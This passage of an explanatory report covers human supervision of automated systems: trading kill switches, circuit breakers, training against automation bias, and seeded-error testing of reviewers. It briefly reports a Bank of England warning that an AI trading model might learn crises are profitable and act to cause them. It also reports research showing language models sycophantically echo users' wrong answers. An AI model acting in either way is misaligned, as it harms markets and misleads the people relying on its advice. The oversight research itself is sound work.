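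A lack of alerts can also mislead supervisors. When Citigroup's system sent a million orders in 2021, the people monitoring it received no alert because a software bug had disabled the control that should have triggered one. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. Based on a rate of 600 orders a second, the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes by then, and Citigroup took up to 18 more minutes to stop it.

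The last control is the kill switch, which immediately cancels any or all of a firm's orders that have not yet traded. It cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought. A needless stop can also do harm, for example by leaving a firm with only one of two trades meant to balance each other. The European Commission therefore requires firms to be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market.

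The intervention rule for radiotherapy plans also applies here. Suppose a needless stop costs $100,000 and a real fault loses $10 million a minute. Stopping a minute sooner is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault exceeds about 1%. Staff should therefore be able to use the switch on suspicion, without first finding the cause or fearing punishment if they are wrong.

The FCA's August 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls found that most of the firms it examined understood their duties, but that their compliance varied significantly, according to the law firm CMS. Another law firm, Charles Russell Speechlys, notes that the review introduced no new rules.

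### AI that trades or advises traders

The failures at Knight and Citigroup did not involve modern AI. Much of what regulators have said about AI in trading consists of warnings about what could happen, but ESMA reports that some firms already use neural networks, generative AI and similar methods to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms then act on these signals, often with no human intervention.

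ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model could add up to a major, untested change. The supervisor could then be watching a system that no longer behaves as it did in testing. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, so ESMA says the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This is difficult for a large neural network, but a hard limit on exposure works even if nobody can explain the model.

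The EU's AI Act adds little to the supervision of automated trading. Its list of high-risk uses does not currently include AI-based algorithmic trading, so the human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 will not apply unless lawmakers extend the list. The trading rules apply even if a trader authorises each order, because a computer has still decided some of the order's details.

If an AI only suggests an investment and the trader carries it out without an algorithm, ESMA does not count this as algorithmic trading. The firm should still have basic controls against erroneous orders, but the detailed rules on testing and monitoring algorithms do not apply. The trader's judgement then becomes the main check on the advice. The trader is in a position more like that of a doctor reading an AI's recommendation than that of someone supervising a fast algorithm, and may make the same kind of commission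 errors as the doctor, acting on advice that is wrong.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, gave the most serious warning in April 2025. It said that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and react the same way under stress, making a shock worse. It also said a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee presented both as future risks.

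A partial precedent, involving simpler models, occurred in August 2007, when many hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies suffered large losses within a few days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo inferred that one or more large funds had sold their holdings quickly, which caused losses at the others and led them to sell too. They relied on a simulated strategy and did not have the funds' trading records, so their explanation is plausible but not certain. The episode also doesn't show that modern AI would make such losses more common, since firms could use AI to develop more varied strategies.

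A supervisor who sees only one firm's trading can do little about this risk. If 20 firms each sell $100 million of the same shares, each order may be within its firm's limits even though the total is $2 billion.

Exchanges and regulators see more of the market, so they are better placed to intervene. Exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. ESMA has drafted new rules on how exchanges set circuit breakers and what they must tell the public, and Markets Media reported that ESMA had sent the draft to the European Commission for a decision. In Britain, the FCA has proposed moving its rules for trading venues into its handbook, along with guidance on what to do in an outage. The law firm A&O Shearman expects the final policy in the first half of 2027.

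Regulators may also lack the information to notice that models are converging. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still in the early stages of tracking how financial firms use AI. A circuit breaker works without that information because it responds to prices, whatever the cause. It gives people a few minutes to find out what is happening, but the algorithms may start selling again when trading resumes.

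## Does training reduce complacency?

Practice with a system's failures can make people better at catching failures of the same kind. There is much less evidence that training makes them more careful in general, and people who are only told that the system can fail still miss many failures. The difference matters because Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to use trained supervisors but doesn't specify what the training must achieve.

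Researchers seem to disagree about whether training works at all. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. But in two experiments Manzey had published with co-authors in 2008, some training did change people's behaviour.

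The review and the 2008 experiments conflict less than they appear to. Simple practice mostly gives people more time with a system that works, and so more reason to trust it. Instructions tell people about failures they have not seen, whereas trainees in the 2008 experiments experienced the failures themselves. The review also set a high standard, which was preventing automation bias, and a course can reduce the bias without preventing it.

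### Practice with false diagnoses

In the first experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on essentially the same task as AutoCAMS, the simulated space capsule. One group only heard that the diagnostic aid could fail, while the other saw it give false diagnoses during training. In the test that followed, the people who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's answers more thoroughly.

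Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants, only five people, accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in one group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training changed how much people checked than that it reduced their mistakes.

### Practice with missed alarms

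A conference paper by the same three researchers, probably about the same experiment, reported that trainees who had seen false diagnoses became suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. But when the aid reported no fault, they checked the readings no more often than the other trainees did. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) then tried the opposite training, with an aid whose diagnoses were always correct but which sometimes failed to report a fault.

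The experimenters recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The aid reported all ten to half of the students, but gave the other half no alarm for two of them. Students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes to make sure they learned of the aid's failures. The experimenters warned both groups that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it.

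The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly. It gave no alarm for the tenth or the thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% (about 8 of 10) failed to notice the tenth fault before the situation became extremely critical, compared with 18% (about 2 of 11) of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. Those trained with missed alarms had been watching more closely, opening about 19 readings a minute in the quiet periods before the first nine faults, compared with 14 for the others. A difference in failure rates that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. With so few people, the true failure rate after this training could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 48%.

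The advantage had disappeared by the second missed alarm, which 22% of the warned students and 18% of the exposed students overlooked. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the exposed students had from the training. The training therefore helped with the first failure, which is still valuable in work where that failure can kill someone.

The warned students probably learned quickly because an unrepaired fault soon pushed the readings out of range. Many supervisors will not get such clear feedback. The injury from a wrong radiotherapy plan can take months to appear, so training is the only time a physicist can be sure of learning that she missed something.

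The false diagnosis at the end fooled 17 of the 23 students (about 74%), split almost equally between the groups. By then, all the students had experienced two missed alarms during the test, so this result alone cannot show that the training failed to carry over. Their behaviour during the first nine faults is better evidence, because the warned students had not yet seen any failure. In that period, both groups opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis.

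During the first nine faults, when the aid was right, students who later rejected its false diagnosis opened 89% of these readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. This does not prove that more checking would have helped the others catch the mistake, because the careful students may also have understood the system better. About one in five of those who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every relevant reading, so training that only makes people open more readings would not have helped them.

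### How specific is the lesson?

Together, the two experiments suggest that experiencing a kind of failure in training protects people against it. Trainees learned to check diagnoses after seeing false ones, and to watch when there was no alarm after the system had missed some. Bahner and colleagues concluded that a course should include failures of every function the system performs.

Psychologists call acting on an alarm "compliance" and relaxing when there is no alarm "reliance". They disagree about whether one can change without the other. The 2008 results suggest that it can, because students who didn't notice when the system failed to raise an alarm were no more likely than the others to accept the false diagnosis. But a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a system could spread to another.

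Neither of the 2008 experiments shows how similar a practice failure has to be to a real one. They compared missing alarms with wrong diagnoses, which are very different problems. A physicist who practises on plans with the wrong dose may or may not get better at spotting an outdated scan. Both are errors in the plan, but she has to look in different places to find them.

Skill at doing the task by hand may also reduce complacency. In the later experiment with 88 students, about 20% of those who had not seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in the missed-alarm experiment. Reichenbach and colleagues report that they admitted only people who had passed a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults by hand. That may have helped, but the experiments also used different versions of the aid and the task, so the comparison cannot show how much.

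### How long does the effect last?

A later experiment left a longer gap between training and testing. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulated process. Some used an aid that worked perfectly, some used one that misdiagnosed faults, and some used one that failed to detect them. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways.

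People who had trained with faults that the aid missed were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. This fits the earlier finding that the lesson is specific to the type of failure people train on, and such training may also give them false confidence in whatever the aid does report. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. A course that covers only missed faults would therefore prepare supervisors for the failure they already handle better.

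The experiment with 88 students had mixed results on how long protection lasts. Among students who had seen the aid fail at the start of the working session, none of 22 accepted its wrong answer after five correct diagnoses, but 2 of 22 did after 20, close to the 3 of 22 among students who had seen no early failure.

A rise from none to two could easily happen by chance, so these numbers are only weak evidence that most of the benefit had gone within about two hours. The people who had seen an early failure were still opening more of the necessary readings at the end. These experiments show an effect on the same day, but none followed people for months, which is how long a supervisor might wait for the next failure.

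### Can training cause too much distrust?

Training can raise the detection rate by making supervisors better at telling good outputs from bad ones, or just by making them more suspicious. When errors are rare, most of the extra objections that come from suspicion alone are to correct outputs. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a supervisor who caught 44% of errors objected to 1.6% of correct outputs. If a course raised her detection rate to 70% only by lowering her threshold for objecting, she would object to 7% of correct outputs.

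Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is wrong. After the course, she would be 26 percentage points more likely to stop it, but she would also object to about 54 additional sound plans. If each of those objections led to a false override, and a missed error did 100 times as much harm as a false override, the course would on average prevent as much harm as 26 false overrides do, while causing about 54 of them. It would still look like a success in a test that counted only the errors she caught.

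The AutoCAMS results show little sign of lasting distrust. People who had seen an early failure opened more readings but did not take significantly longer to accept or reject a diagnosis. Their trust fell again after the second failure, but by less than after the first. In the experiment with the one-week gap, differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test. The harm from distrust is also limited because people learn a specific lesson. Students who had learned to doubt the alarm did not start doubting correct diagnoses.

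However, Bahner and colleagues measured omission and commission errors, not false overrides, so their results cannot show whether the trained students interfered more often when nothing was wrong. The type of failure used in training may matter. Wickens and colleagues note that false alarms had caused more problems than missed ones in research on alarms. A needless check in AutoCAMS also takes only a few clicks and is far less serious than a needless intervention on the road.

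*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) illustrates the difference between suspicion and skill. It describes a short workshop for middle-school students who used a language model to solve science problems. Compared with a control group, students who attended were less likely to accept prompts that left out necessary information, and they asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was likely to produce a poor answer. But they were only slightly better overall at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, and that difference could be due to chance. Their judgements of the model's answers did depend more on how well specified the prompt was, so they had not merely become more critical of every answer.

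### Physicians with training in AI

A general course on AI is easier to provide than practice with planted failures, because it doesn't have to be designed for a particular system. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, Qazi and colleagues studied physicians who had taken such a course. The 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

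The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional references. Half received the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

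Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9%, and those given partly wrong recommendations scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI, 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were correct. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with correct recommendations, its top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with wrong ones, much less often than among physicians who received correct advice.

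The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points instead of 14, which would mean the course halved the loss, or they might have lost the same 14, which would mean it made no difference. The trial was registered as *Trust or Verify?*, with the aim of measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias rather than the effect of training.

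The study also had no group without AI. Correct recommendations may have raised the first group's score above what physicians achieve unaided, so part of the gap could come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from the harm done by bad advice. Wickens and colleagues' experiment on missing and wrong advice had separated these effects.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information misleads people whatever its source. A physician might make the same mistake after reading a wrong textbook entry or hearing a colleague's confident but wrong opinion. To show that people trust a machine too much because it is a machine, researchers would have to give another group the same wrong advice and attribute it to a person. This is a good reason not to attribute the whole drop to automation bias. The objection matters less to a hospital deciding whether to use the model, since a wrong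 diagnosis is just as bad for the patient even if a textbook would also have misled the doctor. It does matter to course designers, because a lecture about AI may not help if the underlying problem is how physicians handle wrong information in general.

So far, few trials in medicine have randomly assigned people to training. A 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only physicians with AI training, because it tested warning cues rather than training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for second-year medical students and says that evidence on automation bias at that stage of training is limited. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used an application with a built-in chatbot.

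Training can also change what the AI tells people. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. If a supervisor gives a model her own answer and asks for a second opinion, it may therefore confirm her mistake. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied this with 60 people who ranked options in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after a lesson in writing prompts, which was either general or specifically about sycophancy.

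When users' mistakes carried over into the AI's responses, its advice got worse and so did the users' final rankings. After the training, the AI repeated users' wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but their errors still influenced it. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that teaching people about AI and prompting may not be enough to make its advice independent. This suggests that clinics may not be able to rely on a chatbot's second opinion to catch a physician's error, since that opinion may depend on how she asks.

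### Teaching people where a system fails

Training can be more specific than a general course if people practise for the situations in which a system is known to fail. This suits partly automated cars, which tend to fail in recognisable situations, such as when lane markings disappear. In DeGuzman's experiment, drivers took control sooner when the automation failed in situations they had learned to recognise than when it failed in other situations. But all the drivers had received this training, so the experiment did not compare them with untrained drivers. Part of the difference would probably exist without any training, because drivers can react to a visible problem on the road.

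Explicit instructions did not prevent the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track study, perhaps because half an hour of smooth driving influenced the drivers more. Some researchers propose simulator practice with rare situations, such as icy roads and near-collisions, so that drivers can feel what the car does and does not do. Pilots practice for emergencies in a similar way. Bahner and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this training to work for the situations it includes, though their students were watching gauges and not driving.

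Even relevant practice does not help people who aren't looking. Uber's operator in Tempe had trained for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, but she was looking at her phone. Failure training may teach supervisors what to look for without preventing boredom or keeping their eyes on the road.

For AI models, the equivalent of driver training is "onboarding", in which people learn a model's strengths and weaknesses before they work with it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes teaching people plain-language rules about when to rely on the model. It also describes an earlier scheme in which people learned about groups of cases and had to describe the groups themselves. That scheme improved performance by 5% on questions about passages of text, but the researchers used an artificial model made for the experiment, so the gain may not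 carry over to a real one.

Onboarding can cover only known weaknesses. If engineers can define a weakness precisely, they may do better to fix it or have the software send those cases to a person. Teaching people about a weakness is most useful when they can recognise the difficult cases and the software cannot. For example, a physicist can learn that the planning software does badly for patients who have recently had surgery, even if the software has no access to the surgical records.

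Telling people a model's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for training. *Effective Human-AI Teams* cites a study in which the accuracy figure people heard at the start substantially affected their trust, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the model at work. That is reassuring if people can tell when the model is wrong, but a supervisor who seldom learns whether an output was correct has little else to base trust on.

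*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of onboarding in an experiment with 418 people in the UK. Participants saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated how accurate it was. Beforehand, one group had seen no examples, while three others had seen confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a great deal.

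Only this last disclosure reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the system's actual performance. Examples of confident and unconfident predictions made no reliable difference. Which set of 15 cases people saw explained much more of the variation than what they had learned beforehand.

Participants also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence against learning from experience, because they did not know the correct diagnoses. The students in AutoCAMS could check the aid against the readings, but a layperson looking at a picture of a mole has no comparable way to tell whether the AI is right.

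Ventura and colleagues measured ratings, not decisions, so their study doesn't show whether the disclosure would have helped anyone catch a mistake. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) explains why ratings and decisions need separate tests. Feedback about an AI system may leave people's stated beliefs unchanged, or change them in the right direction but by too little. It may also change what people say about the system without changing how much they rely on it, which a questionnaire after a course cannot detect.

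The table summarizes the evidence on each type of training. Where everyone in a study had the same training, the training's effect is unknown.

| Training | What changed | What did not change, or is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the aid can fail | Unknown, because everyone in the missed-alarm experiment heard it | 80% of those with only the warning overlooked the first missed alarm |
| Experiencing false diagnoses | Trainees checked diagnoses more thoroughly | They did not look at the readings more often when the aid reported no fault |
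| Experiencing missed alarms | 18% overlooked the first missed alarm in the test, instead of 80% | The advantage disappeared at the second missed alarm, and about 74% of both groups accepted a false diagnosis |
| A 20-hour AI course for physicians | Unknown, because there was no untrained group | Partly wrong advice still lowered scores by 14 percentage points |
| A short AI workshop for school students | They accepted fewer incomplete prompts and asked more follow-up questions | Their overall ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones did not reliably improve |
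| A lesson in writing prompts | The AI repeated fewer of the users' wrong answers | Users' errors still influenced its advice |
| Teaching drivers to recognise likely failures | Unknown, because there was no untrained group | Drivers still took over later when a failure gave no warning |
| Practice on groups of cases for an AI model | Performance on questions about a text rose by 5% | The effect with a real model is unknown |
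| Showing people how small changes to an image alter a prediction | It affected how well trust ratings matched performance | Calibration did not improve over 15 cases, and the effect on decisions is unknown |

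## What should a training programme contain, and how is its effect checked?

Practice with a system's failures has the best experimental support of any training for supervisors. But supervisors also have to recognise unfamiliar forms of failure, take over the work and be willing to stop the system. Airlines, companies that test self-driving cars and airport security services have trained people for similar jobs for years. Research on their methods covers each part of training separately, so it cannot show how well a whole programme would work for AI supervisors.

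### The system's limits and its failures

A course should start with what the system cannot do. For the planning software, this includes which records it never receives, which patients its developers did not test it on and what its summary page leaves out. There is only weak evidence that knowing these limits prevents errors by itself. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, drivers crashed despite explicit instructions about the car's limits. The course should still spend an hour or two on them, because instructors need the same list to design practice cases. They have to update the list with each new version.

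The evidence for practising with failures is better, although it comes from small, short experiments. Because what trainees learn is specific to the kind of failure they practise on, a course should include a failure of every function of the software. For planning software, the physicist should practise on plans with a wrong scan, a wrongly outlined organ, a wrong margin and a miscalculated dose, and on plans where the software should have raised a warning but did not.

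Most of the practice should go to errors that people tend to miss. For physicists checking treatment plans, Gopan and colleagues' tests suggest including more plans with the wrong scan and fewer with the wrong dose. A course with ten wrong doses and no wrong scans would produce good test results but would not help physicists catch a wrong scan in real work.

### Drills that pilots can predict

Airline pilots practise emergencies in realistic simulators, but the drills are often predictable. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes how Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in their training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose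 in unfamiliar ways.

This reveals a weakness in predictable drills but does not show that varied drills work better. A later experiment compared the two directly. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulator of a light two-engined aircraft. Half knew in advance what would fail and practised each failure several times in a row. The others knew only that something would fail, and the order of the failures, their timing and the wind kept changing. In the final test, one engine lost power during take-off and the rudder later became less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

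A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasts. In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually fell below the true speed. Neither group had practised this fault, and both took about equally long to identify it. Variety in practice seems to help people use practised skills in new circumstances, but not solve unrelated problems. This is moderate evidence for including varied surprises in a course.

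Predictable drills can also teach the wrong response. In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, a pilot recalls stall drills so repetitive that airline pilots could all do them easily. The pilot never thought anyone would use the same technique in a real stall, until a DC-8 stalled on a test flight in Virginia in December 1996 and crashed, killing all six people on board. One pilot's account cannot prove that the drills caused the crash, but it is a good reason to ask which responses a drill rewards. If every practice set is full of errors, for example, reviewers may learn to object to everything.

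For the physicist, varied practice means having to spot an outdated scan from different clues. In one case, the date on the scan is obviously too old. In another, the date is missing, and she has to notice that the surgeon's notes describe an operation that the scan does not show. Some practice sets should contain no errors, because even the pilots with varied practice knew that something would fail, and at work she won't know whether anything is wrong.

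A pilot can often hear or feel an engine fail, but a wrong treatment plan may look just like a right one. People who review treatment plans should therefore spend more of their practice on noticing errors than on responding to them.

Another idea from aviation is to train people to a standard instead of for a fixed number of hours. Under the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), airlines analyse each job in detail and base their training and tests on that analysis. This would suit AI supervision, because the length of a course is a poor guide to what people can do afterwards. The physicians misled by wrong advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken a 20-hour course.

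### Takeovers and test drivers

A takeover drill should run from the first sign of trouble until someone has finished the job safely by other means. For example, a trader should practise cancelling every order before looking for the cause, and a physicist should practise putting a treatment plan on hold, telling the oncologist and arranging a replacement. The pilot experiments support rehearsing the response to a failure, but there is little direct evidence on takeover drills for people who supervise AI.

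Test drivers for self-driving cars need these drills most, because they have the least time to respond. California's 2014 rules for testing such cars required training in the system's limits and practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and excluded people with recent drink-driving convictions. According to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, many European airports test job applicants' visual abilities, because some of these abilities are correlated with performance in X-ray screening. But neither good eyesight nor a clean driving record shows that someone will stay attentive through hundreds of uneventful trips.

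Uber's operator in Tempe was well trained, but apparently nobody had reviewed the recordings of her trips. A company that tests self-driving cars should therefore check what its drivers do on ordinary days, for example by watching a random hour of video from each driver every week. This would be less useful in a hospital, because a video of a physicist looking at a screen shows little about what she takes in.

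### How much manual work?

People who never do a task themselves may lose the skills they need to judge how well a system does it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on.

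The researchers did not test pilots who fly without automation, so they could not show that automation caused these problems. But a 1971 experiment found a similar pattern in pilots who had stopped flying for four months. They kept their well-learned hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations declined significantly. Casner and colleagues note that US rules reflect this difference. Pilots can still fly without passengers in good visibility after almost two years away, but they lose the right to fly by instruments after six months.

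The FAA's non-binding guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It says every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand.

The most direct evidence that medical AI deskills doctors comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. Sánchez reports that the study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

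The study was not randomised, and Sánchez points out that seasonal differences, a changing mix of patients or a longer-term trend could explain the drop. Workload could also explain it. The 648 later examinations exclude those that the same doctors did with AI during those months, so the doctors may have been busier overall, and tired doctors may find fewer growths.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

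| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after using the AI differed significantly from its results before. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but the trial did not show that they learned anything lasting from it.

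The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after AI is removed. The studies also used different measures, and a doctor who overlooked more tiny growths would score worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

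Deskilling is therefore plausible but not certain, and none of these studies shows how much manual practice is needed to prevent it. The research on pilots suggests that staff should practise judgement more than dexterity. A physicist could sometimes study the patient's scan and records before she sees the software's plan, and decide for herself where the target is and how large the margins should be. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it.

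Manual work on real patients can also do harm. Going by the larger gain in the colonoscopy trials, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in about 15 fewer patients in every 100. Where AI helps that much, doctors should practise on recordings or simulators. The experienced doctors in Norway did no better with AI, so occasional unassisted examinations would do their patients little harm. A hospital could start with a small fixed amount of manual work, test unassisted performance every few months and increase the amount if performance falls.

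### Authority and refreshers

Training cannot give supervisors authority they don't have, but a drill can show whether their authority exists only on paper, as was the case in some of Poland's employment offices. Managers should therefore take part in the drills. If the physicist holds back a plan and the manager on duty tells her to release it, the clinic has learned that she lacks the authority to stop a plan in practice, which more training for physicists won't fix.

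Little evidence shows that practice makes people more willing to stop a system. The physicians in the sepsis simulation rarely gave in to pressure from the nurse, which suggests that many clinicians may need little help when the danger is obvious. Drills should use doubtful cases, such as one where a scan date might be a clerical error and the oncologist wants to start treatment that afternoon. Staff also need to see that nobody punishes them for a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary.

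The case for refreshers is stronger. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies that found airport screeners need both initial and recurrent training to keep detecting threats well, and international regulations require both. The best interval between refreshers for people who supervise AI is unknown. Pilots' mental skills faded within four months, so a short session every month or quarter seems more sensible than one long course a year. There should also be an extra session after a software update, because the update may introduce failures that nobody has practised.

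### False threats in real baggage

Airport screeners also practise while they work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When screeners report the threat, a message immediately appears saying it was false. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get regular feedback, which they would otherwise almost never get. The software also records how many of the false threats each screener finds. Under an EU regulation, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum score to take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work.

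The scores are useful only if the false threats look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images containing false threats. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Screeners at this airport found 88% of the false threats on average. If they recognised some of these as fakes, they probably find a smaller share of real weapons.

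Laboratory experiments suggest that false targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 displays that each contained a T to 250 ordinary ones, and gave feedback after each added display. This raised the share of displays with a T to 25%, and students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

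In another of their experiments, students looked for two different letters. When all the extra targets were one letter, students got no better at finding the other. In a further experiment, 80% of the extra targets were one letter, and detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The improvement occurred even without feedback, so Becker and colleagues think it came mainly from making the target seem more common. Feedback still appeared to help people find the letter that was rare among the extra targets.

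False alarms remained rare in these experiments, unlike in Wolfe and colleagues' earlier test of bursts of frequent targets. The letters may have been too easy to tell apart to cause false alarms, so extra targets might still increase them in harder work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was also better at real airports that used false threats than at those that did not, although these airports may have differed in other ways.

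A clinic can copy the method but should expect less from it, because weapons look somewhat alike, whereas a wrong scan and a wrong margin have almost nothing in common. If the clinic plants only wrong doses, physicists will probably get no better at noticing wrong scans.

### What seeded errors can measure

An organisation that never tests its supervisors often has only their override rate to go on, and a low rate is ambiguous. If the physicist stops one plan in 1,000 and is always right to do so, the software could be making one error per 1,000 plans and she catches them all, or it could be making five and she catches a fifth of them.

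Seeded errors can distinguish these possibilities. They are known errors placed in supervisors' ordinary work to see whether they catch them. The share they catch estimates their detection rate, d, but the estimate is rough when there are few seeded errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. Even if she catches all 30 of 30, her true miss rate could be nearly 10%. She would have to catch about 300 in a row to show with similar confidence that it is below 1%.

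The table shows how the interval narrows for someone who catches 80%, and how many real plans the clinic would have to review if it added one seeded error for every 50.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Real plans reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 2,500 |
| 120 | 96 | 72% to 86% | 6,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 20,000 |

These intervals account only for chance variation. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, using more of them will make the estimate more precise but still wrong. Clinics should base the seeded errors on real incidents where possible.

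Seeding also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert. Their results would then overstate how well they worked before seeding began, or would work after it stopped. If real errors occur once in 1,000 plans, seeding one plan in 50 makes errors about 20 times as common. Seeding one in 500 would only triple the number of errors, but a physicist who reviews 1,000 plans a year would see just two seeded errors. The best compromise is probably to seed often, combine results across the team and make seeding permanent, so that the clinic keeps any extra alertness.

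To check a course, a clinic has to compare results from before and after it. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% of errors caught, it needs about 80 seeded errors each time. It also needs a comparison group that has not yet taken the course, because people may improve by taking the test twice. The clinic should count objections to sound plans, with a second reviewer deciding whether each was justified, to tell whether staff have better judgement or are only more suspicious. To apply both of Schlicker and colleagues' tests of successful oversight, it would also need to know how well the software and the staff each do alone.

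### Safety, secrecy and fairness

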